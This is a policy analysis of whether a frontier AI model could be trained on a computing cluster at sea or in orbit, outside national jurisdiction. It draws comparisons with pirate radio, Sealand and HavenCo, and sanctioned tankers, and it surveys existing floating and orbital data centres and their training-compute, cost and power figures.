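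A ship with a foreign flag would have been a harder target, so governments mostly went after the people who kept the ships running. The main instrument was the Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts transmitted from Stations* (1965). Each party had to make it a crime to set up or operate a station on a ship or aircraft outside national territory, or knowingly to help one. Helping included:

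- providing or repairing equipment;
- providing supplies;
- transporting people, equipment or supplies;
- ordering or producing material for broadcast, including advertisements; and
- providing advertising services.

Each party had to apply these rules to its own citizens, even on the high seas, and to foreigners on its territory or ships. Rescuing people in distress remained legal. Parties could choose whether to apply the rules to fixed platforms like REM Island.

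Robertson notes that the agreement created no new kind of jurisdiction. Any state could already punish its own citizens and anyone on its soil, and some had done so. A written answer in Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, lists Nordic and Belgian laws of 1962 against financing or supplying the stations. If states acted together, a station cut off by one country could not buy its fuel and food in the next. But this became effective only as states joined. The agreement came into force in October 1967 with only a few parties. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, France ratified it in 1968, Germany in 1970 and Greece in 1979.

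Britain had the most stations off its coast, but its authorities did not intervene at first, according to Grimmelmann (2012) in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, a history based partly on unsealed government files. Attitudes changed in June 1966, when one radio entrepreneur shot another dead after a quarrel over a fort. Parliament passed the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act in July 1967. From 14 August, the Act barred British citizens from taking part in broadcasts from the high seas and barred anyone in the United Kingdom from assisting the stations or advertising on them.

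David Sparvell, a British radio amateur, recalls in ARRL's *Surfin': More Radio Piracy on the High Seas* (2009) that every station except Radio Caroline then shut down. Grimmelmann says more cautiously that the act drove most of them off the air. By either account, the act closed most of the industry without direct action against any ship.

Caroline survived by moving its offices to Amsterdam and supplying its ships from there. The Netherlands had acted quickly against REM Island, but it did not put the European agreement into Dutch law until January 1974. Caroline also protected its advertisers by mixing dummy commercials with genuine ones, so that prosecutors could not easily tell who had paid. One of its ships sank in a storm in 1980, but according to Grimmelmann the station kept broadcasting from the sea for two decades after the act. *Sinking the Radio Pirates* argues that British governments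 began by controlling activities within Britain's borders and later added regulation at sea, in a campaign that lasted from 1964 to 1991.

Robertson thinks the conventional stations could probably have put the pirate radio stations out of business within weeks by playing the same music. Similarly, if it were easier to build data centres on land, only customers who wanted to avoid the law itself would still have a reason to use ones at sea.

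### Sealand and HavenCo

Forts were riskier than ships, because the government could argue that they stood in British waters. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran a radio station from a fort less than two miles out until a court fined him £100 in 1966. He moved to Roughs Tower, seven miles off the coast, and on 2 September 1967 declared it the Principality of Sealand.

Sealand, the sea fort occupied by Roy Bates, has lasted because nobody in the British government thought removing it was worth the trouble. The government offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. In 1968 it prosecuted Bates and his son, who had fired a pistol across the bow of a ship servicing a buoy, but the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the fort. Officials met the next month and agreed that Bates was "doing no actual harm, so far as was known". They saw no pressing reason to use force or pass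 a special law. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles, which brought Sealand inside it, but still did not evict him.

American officials acted more quickly when a ship flew Sealand's flag near New York. In 1987, Allan Weiner broadcast from a Honduran-flagged ship off Long Island for five days before the Coast Guard and the Federal Communications Commission arrested him. He tried again in 1988 under Sealand's flag, and the government served a restraining order within three days of the first broadcast. A court ruled that the ship was American despite its flag, because Weiner had registered it in Maine to get it out of Boston harbour.

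HavenCo, which opened on Sealand in 2000, was the closest thing so far to a computing cluster outside national jurisdiction. Its founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to store data where no court could reach it. They expected their typical customer to be a company protecting its records from subpoenas. They prohibited spam, child pornography and laundering drug money. Their business plan projected annual revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. It included links to several countries in case Britain cut one, armed guards, and nitrogen-filled server rooms that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. If Britain asserted its authority, the company planned to accept British law and operate as an ordinary hosting centre.

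Most of this, including the nitrogen, never existed. Lackey admitted in 2003 that the server rooms were nearly empty and that the company had kept visitors out so they wouldn't notice. The cable link to England came late, then failed for two months when its provider went bankrupt. The satellite link that replaced it carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection of the time. HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites.

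Demand was low because moving a server offshore did not solve the customers' legal problems. A company with its records on Sealand still had offices in some country, and a court there could order it to produce the records and jail its managers if they refused. Gambling firms needed to take payments, so they set up companies in the countries where their players lived, and usually rented servers there too. Lackey said hosting on Sealand cost about ten times as much as hosting on land. Serious criminals had no use for Sealand either, since they could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card.

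HavenCo also fell out with its hosts, the Bates family, to whom it owed large sums under a contract that had assumed quick profits. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission, and the family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act. Lackey decided to leave. He says the family agreed to take over the company and repay its debts, then broke the agreement within days and kept his computers. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put in a lot and got almost nothing back. Lackey could have sued, but a court that agreed to hear the case would probably also have ruled that Sealand was not a state. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

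Scholars disagree about why HavenCo failed. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu stress governments' power over the intermediaries it needed, especially banks, and Jonathan Zittrain makes a similar point about internet providers. Grimmelmann calls this account incomplete and argues that HavenCo failed from too little law, since it had rejected every legal system that could have enforced its own contract.

HavenCo's dependence on banks helps to explain why it attracted so few customers, and the lack of a court explains why its founders lost the business to their landlord. Neither problem required a government to act against HavenCo directly. Grimmelmann notes that the dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's connections than any government did.

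### Sanctioned tankers

The tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in defiance of Western sanctions show that evasion can also work on a large scale. Estimates of the size of this "shadow fleet" range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. The European Union alone had sanctioned nearly 600 by the end of 2025. Many are old ships that often change names, owners and flags, and some claim the flag of a country that never registered them. The trade has lasted for years because the oil has buyers, mostly in Asia, whose governments do not apply the sanctions.

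Sanctions alone do not give a navy the right to board a foreign ship on the high seas, so governments have looked for defects in ships' registration. In September 2025 French forces boarded the *Boracay* because they doubted its claimed Beninese nationality. They detained the captain but let the ship go within about a week.

The United States has gone further. On 10 December 2025 its forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela under a warrant from an American court, and Guyana confirmed that the ship had been falsely flying its flag. Later that month another tanker, the *Bella 1*, fled across the Atlantic with the US Coast Guard in pursuit. Its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull during the chase, and Russia registered the ship under a new name. American forces seized it on 7 January 2026 between Iceland and Scotland. The White House called the ship stateless because it had earlier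 flown a false flag, while Russia called the seizure a breach of the law of the sea.

Smaller countries have had less success against ships with a strong protector. When Estonia tried to stop the flagless tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace and the ship sailed on to Russia. Finland boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker suspected of cutting undersea cables with its anchor in December 2024, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case against its officers in October 2025 because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters and other countries had jurisdiction.

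### How a computing cluster compares

| | Offshore radio | HavenCo | Sanctioned tankers | Training cluster at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Boats from nearby ports | Supply boats and a data link | Crews, repair yards and registries | Chips, spare parts, fuel and engineers |
| Customers ashore | Advertisers | Gambling sites that also needed banks | Refineries in countries that ignore the sanctions | None during training, and perhaps none later |
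| Visibility | Anyone with a radio could find it | The founders sought publicity | The ship is visible, but its owner may not be | The platform is visible, but the computation is not |
| Value at stake | A ship and a transmitter | A few servers | Up to about $120 million of oil per ship | About $300 million for 10,000 H100 chips |
| Harm before enforcement | Ends when the broadcasts end | Little | Each delivery pays the seller | The finished model can leave first |

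A ban on supplies worked against radio ships because they kept needing deliveries, but a computing cluster at sea might not. Ten thousand H100s drawing 13 megawatts would use roughly 80,000 litres of diesel a day, or about 8 million litres over a 100-day run, which a small tanker can carry. A 100-megawatt cluster would need nearly eight times as much, which would still fit in one large tanker. With spare parts and engineers aboard, an operator could in principle finish a run without calling at a port. A supply ban would therefore have to take effect before the platform sailed, and chips would be the obvious thing to restrict.

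The comparison is weakest on customers. A radio station needed advertisers for income, and a casino on Sealand needed to be able to take bets. But a developer could train a model for its own use, and a government could train one for its army, without any paying customers ashore. An owner who meant to rent out the chips would be in much the same position as HavenCo, and would have to persuade customers to pay more for the service even though they would still be answerable to their own courts.

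Radio stations also had to commit their offence in public, since anyone, including the police, could tune in. A platform the size of a ship is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images do not show what its chips are computing. The tankers are a better comparison, because governments can usually find them and spend most of their effort establishing who owns them and whose flag they may fly.

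The value of the equipment could help or hurt a government trying to control a cluster outside its jurisdiction. At about $30,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, compared with about $120 million for two million barrels of oil at $60 each. An owner with that much at stake would want insurance, a reliable flag and a court to protect the investment. Without them, the cluster would be vulnerable to private groups as well as navies. In 1978 a German lawyer's group seized Sealand, and Bates had to retake it by helicopter. But a state that owned or sponsored such a cluster would have a strong reason to defend it, as Russia tried to do with its tankers.

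Timing is the most serious difference. When the police silenced REM Island, the harm ended with the broadcasts, so Britain could take three years over its law and still get most of what it wanted. A training run produces a model that can still be used after the cluster is shut down. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. HavenCo's satellite link would have needed about four years to send that much data, but it fits on a single drive that someone can carry away in a bag. The Dutch took 107 days in 1964, which was unusually fast, and they had a nearly unanimous parliament and a fixed target 10 kilometres away. If a navy took as long to reach a computing cluster, someone might have removed the model before the navy seized the chips.

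## Floating and orbital data centres built so far

Since HavenCo's website went offline in 2008, several organisations have run computers on the seabed, on floating platforms and in orbit. The largest of these data centres, in Chinese waters off Shanghai, has a capacity of about 24 megawatts, nearly twice what the 10,000 chips on a BlueSea barge would have needed. Nobody has yet opened a commercial data centre on the high seas, although Panthalassa is preparing to.

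| Project | Place and connection | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has run** | | | |
| Project Natick (Microsoft) | Seabed off Orkney, Scotland; cable | 864 servers, 240 kW | Ran 2018–2020; project ended 2024 |
| Hainan (Highlander) | Seabed off southern China; cable | One module at first | Since 2023 |
| Shanghai | Under Chinese waters; offshore wind | About 24 MW | Full operation since May 2026 |
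| Yokohama float | Near the Japanese coast; solar power | Shipping containers | Trial until March 2027 |
| Starcloud-1 | Low orbit; radio | One H100 chip | Launched November 2025 |
| Three-Body constellation (China) | Low orbit; radio and lasers | 12 satellites at first | First launch May 2025 |
| **Built or under construction** | | | |
| Ocean-3 (Panthalassa) | North Pacific, drifting; satellite | About 30 kW | Final checks, December 2026 |
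| Keppel | Singapore, floating | Four storeys | Opens 2028 |
| **Designed** | | | |
| Ocean-4 (Panthalassa) | Open ocean, drifting; satellite | About 200 kW | Planned for 2027 |
| Suncatcher (Google) | Low orbit; lasers | Two test satellites | Planned for early 2027 |
| Seatrium | Barge at a jetty | 30 MW | Approved in principle |
| Samsung Heavy Industries | Floating | 50 MW | Design |
| Blue Core (Mocean) | Moored offshore; satellite | 0.5–1 MW per unit | From 2030 |
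| SpaceX | Low orbit | Up to a million satellites | Applied for a US licence in 2026 |

### Data centres near the coast

Project Natick is the best-documented test of computers under the sea. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed 12.2-metre capsule of servers 35.6 metres to the seabed off Orkney. According to Chin and colleagues, one cable supplied its power and carried its data. The engineers filled the capsule with nitrogen to prevent corrosion, which HavenCo had promised to do but had not. A heat exchanger in the hull passed the servers' heat to the sea.

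Natick's servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land. Kshetri reports Microsoft's hypothesis that they benefited from less oxygen and humidity, a steadier temperature and the absence of technicians bumping into them. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show how much the sea contributed. A sealed, nitrogen-filled room on land might do nearly as well. Natick held ordinary cloud servers, whereas the chips that train AI models run hotter and tend to fail more often.

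Microsoft ended the project in 2024 without saying why. Kshetri mentions two explanations that outside analysts have suggested: environmental permits and the difficulty of upgrading the equipment. The second is especially plausible for AI, because chip makers release much faster models every year or two, and replacing even one chip means raising the entire sealed capsule.

Highlander, a Beijing company, put its first module on the seabed off Hainan in 2023, with a cable for power and data. A Shanghai project cost $226 million and takes power from offshore wind turbines. Sacra's *AI Compute Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy* gives its capacity as 24 megawatts, which implies a cost of about $9.4 million per megawatt. Chin and colleagues estimate only $1.5–2.5 million per megawatt for an offshore platform, which they call broadly comparable to building on land, but their estimate probably leaves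 out much of what a working data centre needs.

Kshetri says that the Shanghai centre uses at least 30% less electricity than traditional data centres, but the saving depends heavily on which data centres count as traditional. According to Chin and colleagues, Natick used about 1.07 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computers. The average for old and new data centres worldwide was 1.58 in 2023, but Google's data centres on land averaged 1.09 in 2025. Seawater cooling therefore saves a lot of electricity compared with an old air-conditioned building and almost none compared with the best modern ones, though it also saves fresh water.

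Data centres that float near land avoid some of Natick's problems. The one near Yokohama consists of shipping containers on a platform with its own solar panels and batteries. In Singapore, the infrastructure company Keppel began building a four-storey floating data centre in 2026. Seatrium's engineless barge, whose design Bureau Veritas has examined, would carry six 5-megawatt modules and generate its own electricity, according to the trade magazine Offshore. Technicians could walk onto a barge at a jetty, so repairs would be about as easy as on land.

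The shipbuilder Seatrium has only an "approval in principle", meaning that an inspection company sees no fundamental obstacle to the concept. It still needs a customer, a detailed design and a site. Larger schemes are at a similarly early stage. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) surveys designs of up to 200 megawatts, including one by South Korea's Samsung Heavy Industries and its partner Mousterian. Sacra puts Samsung's floating design at 50 megawatts. A data centre of either size would be much larger than anything now at sea.

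### Panthalassa's drifting nodes

Unlike all of these, Panthalassa's machines have no cable, anchor or mooring. Each "node" is a steel sphere at the surface with a long tube hanging below it. As the waves lift and drop the node, the inertia of the water in the tube forces some of it up into a pressurised reservoir. The water then runs back down through a turbine, which drives a generator. The shape of the lower hull also pushes water backwards, so the node always moves forward and only needs steering.

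The sea cools the computers, which are in a sealed, nitrogen-filled compartment and communicate through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Garth Sheldon-Coulson, the chief executive, explained the design in a May 2026 interview with Latitude Media, *Building inference data centers on the high seas*. He expects most nodes to produce about 400 kilowatts, with a range from 200 kilowatts to a megawatt. At the earlier figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, a 400-kilowatt node could run about 300 chips.

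Ocean-3, a wave-powered data centre, is 170 feet long and 25 feet wide, produces about 30 kilowatts and carries AI chips, according to *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. That is enough power for about 23 H100s. Sheldon-Coulson said in May that it would be in the water in October, but in early December 2026 it was in Everett, Washington, for final checks. On 4 December, The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* still described it as waiting to leave. Ocean-4, the first commercial model, should follow in 2027 with about 200 kilowatts, enough for about 150 H100s.

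The company's earlier tests were short, and at least its two main prototypes stayed close to land. HeraldNet's *That mysterious floating object near Everett* reports that Ocean-1 in 2021 and Ocean-2 in 2024 both went to the Strait of Juan de Fuca, a narrow channel between Washington State and Canada. OpenEI's *Ocean-2 Puget Sound Trial*, an entry in a marine energy database, says the second test lasted three weeks. The test covered power generation and the satellite link. Panthalassa has also run computers at sea, but Ocean-3 and its sister vessels will be the first to run AI models there.

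Panthalassa raised $140 million in May 2026 and later another $250 million, which valued the company at $1.95 billion. Sheldon-Coulson expects the chips to have power at least 99% of the time, with a battery to cover two to four hours of weak waves, and expects electricity to cost about four cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures come from simulations using 11 years of weather records, and the company has not yet kept a node at sea through a winter.

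Panthalassa plans to deploy Ocean-3 in the North Pacific off Oregon and Washington. From early 2028, it plans to deploy much larger nodes in the Southern Hemisphere, because the waves there average more than four metres and are nearly constant. It wants its factories near those waters so that a tug would have to tow each node only about 50 miles out, and the node would then continue under its own power. At 50 miles, the node would still be in a country's exclusive economic zone, but its final position, hundreds or thousands of miles out, could be on the high seas.

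The main accounts of the project do not name the flag the nodes will fly. Latitude Media's host asked which jurisdictions would apply so far from land, but the conversation never returned to the subject. The Journal's report does not name a flag for Ocean-3. Panthalassa is an American company with American investors, so the United States would have a claim to regulate it whichever flag it chose.

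Sheldon-Coulson says that his nodes are unsuitable for traditional training, which needs tightly connected clusters of around 100 megawatts in one place. He wants to use them for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and for part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The nodes would run the attempts and send the results to a cluster on land, which would update the model.

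The satellite link's limited capacity is the reason for this division of labour. Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres* puts it at one to two gigabits per second per node. In a typical training cluster, each H100 has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. The chips in a 300-chip node would together share less than a hundredth of the bandwidth one H100 usually has. Nearby nodes can also communicate by radio, but Panthalassa doesn't regard this as important for its business.

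The link is fast enough to move a finished model. Sending the two-terabyte, trillion-weight model from the comparison with HavenCo would take between two and five hours. A slow link therefore makes it hard to train a model across nodes but does little to stop somebody from copying a model off a node.

### Other offshore designs

Mocean Energy of Edinburgh has a similar plan, except that its Blue Core units would stay moored and use solar panels as well as waves. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mocean's trial unit survived 13 months at sea and kept generating in waves as high as 40 feet. But the unit produced only about 10 kilowatts, a fiftieth of Mocean's goal of 500 kilowatts per unit. The company hopes to have a gigawatt at sea within five years, which is ambitious because it doesn't expect to start commercial deployment until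 2030.

Aikido Technologies would use floating wind turbines for its data centres. ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’* says Aikido planned a 100-kilowatt unit off Norway by the end of 2026 and a project of 15 to 18 megawatts off the United Kingdom in 2028. Japan's Mitsui O.S.K. Lines prefers a data centre on a ship moored in port, powered from the shore or another vessel.

### Salt, storms and broken chips

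Seawater corrodes steel, and barnacles and weeds grow on submerged surfaces. To limit the damage, Panthalassa uses a rigid hull whose only moving part is the turbine, and spends heavily on marine coatings. Coatings account for nearly a quarter of a node's cost excluding the battery, and steel for about half. The water in the system mostly recirculates, which brings in fewer nutrients for growth. This approach seems sensible, but three weeks in a sheltered strait is too short to test it.

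Storms are a bigger danger to floating machines than to a capsule on the seabed. The best places to collect wave energy are the roughest, so moving to calmer water would also reduce the power supply. A cable to shore would add another weak point and a large expense. Bryson Robertson, an energy researcher at the University of Victoria, told the Journal that laying one can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven, according to TechSpot.

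Sound may also endanger underwater servers. Water carries sound well, and Md Jahidul Islam of the University of Florida has studied whether attackers could use it to disrupt them. Panthalassa told Fortune that this was "a non-issue" because its machines use solid-state storage, which has no spinning disks to disturb (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). That answers the concern about disks, but Islam is also concerned that faults are harder to monitor in an isolated data centre, which applies to any machine far from its owner.

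Repair is probably the main limit on open-ocean computing. Panthalassa plans to bring a faulty node back to the dock, which Sheldon-Coulson says would take a week or two, and then swap its computers there. Blaze Media's *Does this stealthy startup hold the key to keeping data centers out* gives the nodes' speed as about 30 miles a day. At that speed, a node could travel 420 miles in two weeks, but one 1,000 miles out would need more than a month to return. A node that slow would also be very easy for a coastguard to catch.

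The economics favour leaving a damaged node at sea for a while. Blaze Media puts the price of a node at about $1 million, whereas 300 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. This is consistent with Sheldon-Coulson's statement that the node itself may be only a fifth to a tenth of the total cost. An owner would want to keep most of the chips working, and would bring the node in when enough had failed or better ones were available.

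### Computers in orbit

The orbital projects have so far been tiny. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025. It used the chip to train NanoGPT, a small teaching model, on the complete works of Shakespeare, and to run a version of Google's Gemma model. This showed that a modern AI chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit. But NanoGPT is small enough that many students have trained it on a single chip at home, and a single chip doesn't need the fast connections that make a large cluster difficult to build.

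China has more satellites but not much more computing power. In May 2025 it launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which process images and other data in orbit instead of sending it all to Earth. Their announced total of five quadrillion operations per second is roughly what three H100s can do. China plans to expand the constellation to thousands of satellites. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study from the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of China's military and intelligence strategy as well as a computing project.

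Google's Project Suncatcher targets large AI workloads more directly. Its engineers propose groups of 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of the group's centre and exchanging data by laser. They have demonstrated a link of 800 gigabits per second in each direction, but only on a laboratory bench. When Google announced the project in November 2025, it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

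SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital data centres, with up to a million satellites. In February 2026, five days after SpaceX filed its application, the Federal Communications Commission accepted it for review, which only begins the process. By August, SpaceX was also developing AI satellites with Nvidia, as 袁 reported in *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海* (2026).

### Heat, radiation and cost

Space is cold, but a vacuum is a good insulator. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. The power that a radiator emits is

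P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in metric units) and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good one. At 47°C, or 320 kelvin, each square metre emits about 535 watts per side. A flat panel that radiates from both sides would therefore need nearly 1,000 square metres per megawatt, and somewhat more once it absorbed heat from the Sun and the Earth.

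Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, doubts that cooling a large data centre in orbit is feasible. She cites a calculation that it would take 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. By the formula above, that area would serve a data centre of roughly 100 to 200 megawatts. The solar panels would have to be even larger, at about 3,000 square metres per megawatt assuming 25% efficiency, so anyone who can launch and unfold them can probably manage the radiators too. Cooling is better understood as a serious cost than as a physical impossibility, and NSDPI attributes more than a third of an orbital data centre's operating costs to it.

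Radiation causes errors in chips and gradually wears them out. Google's engineers tested the company's AI chips in a proton beam and found that the memory began to malfunction only after almost three times the dose they expected over five years. This is encouraging, but a test on a few chips is weak evidence of how often errors would occur in a cluster of thousands. NSDPI expects operators to replace chips every five or six years by launching new satellites, since they could not send technicians.

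Satellites can also collide. Designers of a large cluster have to choose between one huge structure, with solar panels kilometres long that bend and sway, and many small satellites flying close together. NSDPI notes that a single failure could disable an entire large structure. Small satellites are easier to replace, but they may have to stay within hundreds of metres of one another to keep their links fast, and at that distance a small error could cause a collision.

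The dispute over cost is easier to assess because Andrew McCalip has published a cost model, which NSDPI uses. In his model, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on land, excluding chips. Launch, at an assumed $1,600 per kilogram, accounts for a large part of the difference. Even at $1 per kilogram, the orbital version would cost $58.9 billion because the satellites are expensive.

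The model leaves out the chips, which a buyer would have to pay for in either place, so it makes orbit look relatively more expensive than it would be. A gigawatt could run about 780,000 H100s, which would cost about $23.5 billion at $30,000 each. Adding this to both totals reduces the ratio from about eight to about four. But the model also leaves out maintenance and insurance, which are likely to cost more in orbit.

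An orbital data centre would cost $15.4 billion before chips, slightly less than one on land, if launch prices fell to $30 per kilogram, satellite hardware cost less than half as much, each kilogram of satellite supplied nearly three times the power, and several other things improved. NSDPI calls the launch price ambitious even for 2040. SpaceX may be more optimistic, but it also has a financial interest in attracting investors. Tokos points out that orbital data centres featured prominently in the company's June 2026 share offering, before it had shown that they would work.

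### From one machine to thousands

Small prototypes are poor evidence about large clusters, partly because small prototypes have few chip failures. McCalip's model assumes that 9% of chips fail each year. At that rate, Ocean-3 would lose about two of its 23 chips a year, and its operator could ignore them. A cluster of 10,000 chips would lose two or three every day. In ordinary training, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failure can stop the run until software removes the faulty chip and restarts from a saved copy.

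On land, technicians replace failed chips. A remote cluster would need spares already installed, about 250 (2.5%) for a 100-day run with 10,000 chips. That is affordable, but the switches, cables and cooling pumps need spares too, and the failure of one of these parts can disable many chips at once. No data centre at sea or in orbit is yet large enough to test whether an operator can manage these failures without people on site.

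The operator of a fleet must also keep hundreds of machines from drifting into one another or into shipping lanes, find enough satellite capacity for them in one area, and cope with storms that hit them all on the same day. Panthalassa expects to have three Ocean-3 nodes at sea by the summer of 2027. They will test steering and communication within a small group, but together they would produce less power than Natick used.

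### Why the developers are leaving land

Nearly all the projects at sea are in national waters or intended for them. Mocean presents this as an advantage, since a country with its own offshore data centre would not have to rent from another country's cloud. Panthalassa is the clear exception, because its business depends on the strong waves far from any coast. The orbital projects are outside every country's territory, but a state is still responsible for them.

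None of these developers cites avoiding AI regulation as a reason. Panthalassa's announcement, in StorageNewsletter's *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million to Power AI at Sea*, lists the shortage of grid capacity and cooling water, supply problems, slow permits and the effects on local communities. Of these, slow permits are the closest to a complaint about government. According to the Hindustan Times report, having no anchor or tether "avoids permitting", and Sheldon-Coulson says that touching the seabed has regulatory consequences. The rules in question concern land, cables and marine habitats rather than AI.

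Peter Thiel's involvement makes some people suspect a political motive. He led Panthalassa's $140 million funding round, and in 2008 he gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute. Rogelberg reports that Thiel seems to have become less optimistic since then about seasteading's near-term prospects. Thiel's statement on the investment focused on the demand for computing power. Elon Musk came closer to a political argument when he wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now" after critics of data-centre construction did well in the November 2026 elections. These critics mostly objected to the buildings' effects on electricity supplies and neighbourhoods.

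Panthalassa plans to sell tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, on spot markets. This would be of little use to a customer who wanted to train a model in secret, because a buyer of tokens receives a model's answers and has no control over the chips. But Sheldon-Coulson also expects to offer outside customers a choice of computers to put aboard, and a customer who rented a whole node could decide what it ran.

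## Who could train a frontier model on such a cluster

A customer who rented one of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt nodes would have about 150 chips, enough to run a large model but far too few to train a frontier model. BlueSea's 10,000 chips are a better test case. A private owner could conceivably buy that many, and they would fit on one barge.

### How big a run 10,000 chips could do

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

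training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is what a chip can do under ideal conditions, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), BlueSea would perform

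10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling.

This happens to equal Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, though the estimate's range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. BlueSea could therefore have trained one of the best models of early 2025 if its owner had known how.

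The inputs for BlueSea are uncertain too. At 30% utilisation, which is plausible for a remote cluster with frequent breakdowns, the total falls to 2.6 × 10²⁵. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training. The owner could also train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A 150-day run in 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁶.

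How far BlueSea is from the frontier depends on which model it is compared with. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On those figures, BlueSea is about 15 times too small for a frontier run, and the gap is widening.

On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

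"Most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks the biggest models probably used more. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, released in June, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next large run. He has no inside information, but his guesses are useful as a high estimate.

The table shows what each of these runs would require to finish in 100 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. The last column expresses the power as a number of nodes like Panthalassa's Ocean-4.

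| Run | FLOP | H100s | Power | 200 kW nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueSea | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 MW | 70 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW | 200 |
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 88,000 | 123 MW | 610 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 205 MW | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's next large run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 440,000 | 610 MW | 3,100 |
| Everything a gigawatt can do | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 710,000 | 1,000 MW | 5,000 |

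Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, so a cluster built in 2027 would need fewer than 70 vessels. However, nobody has yet operated a fleet of even three such nodes.

### Hulls, chips and staff

A barge would be much simpler than a fleet. If built, Seatrium's 30-megawatt design could carry twice BlueSea's number of chips in a single hull.

The hull would also cost much less than the chips, which would cost $300 million. A 14-megawatt platform would add only $21–35 million by Chin and colleagues' estimate for offshore platforms, or about $130 million at the Shanghai project's cost per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per chip including the buildings, power equipment and network. At that rate BlueSea would cost $500 million, and there is no obvious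 reason why building at sea would be cheaper than building on land.

The $300–500 million is the price of owning the cluster, and one training run uses up only a small part of it. If the chips stay useful for four years, a 100-day run accounts for about 7% of their value, or $20 million. Published costs for frontier runs usually include only this share of the hardware. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates and puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A buyer who wants a single model and cannot resell the chips has to pay the cluster's full price.

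Replacing failed chips adds a little more to the cost. At the 9% annual failure rate in McCalip's cost model, BlueSea's owner would replace 900 chips a year, for $27 million. The 250 spares for a single 100-day run would cost $7.5 million.

The number of staff is harder to estimate. Chin and colleagues expect technicians to visit offshore data centres periodically, as they do unmanned oil and gas platforms, rather than live aboard. That may work for ordinary servers, but a training cluster that loses two or three chips a day needs someone on site. A barge could probably manage with a dozen technicians working in shifts, plus a marine crew. Technicians could not make regular visits to 70 separate nodes, so the operator would have to install the spares in advance and accept that some nodes would go offline. The engineers who run the training can work from an office on land, where the government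 with jurisdiction over the office can easily reach them.

### Why the links matter

Seventy nodes with 150 chips each have about as many chips as one barge, but they can't train a model in the same way. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, the chips have to exchange updates after every step, which can mean several times a second.

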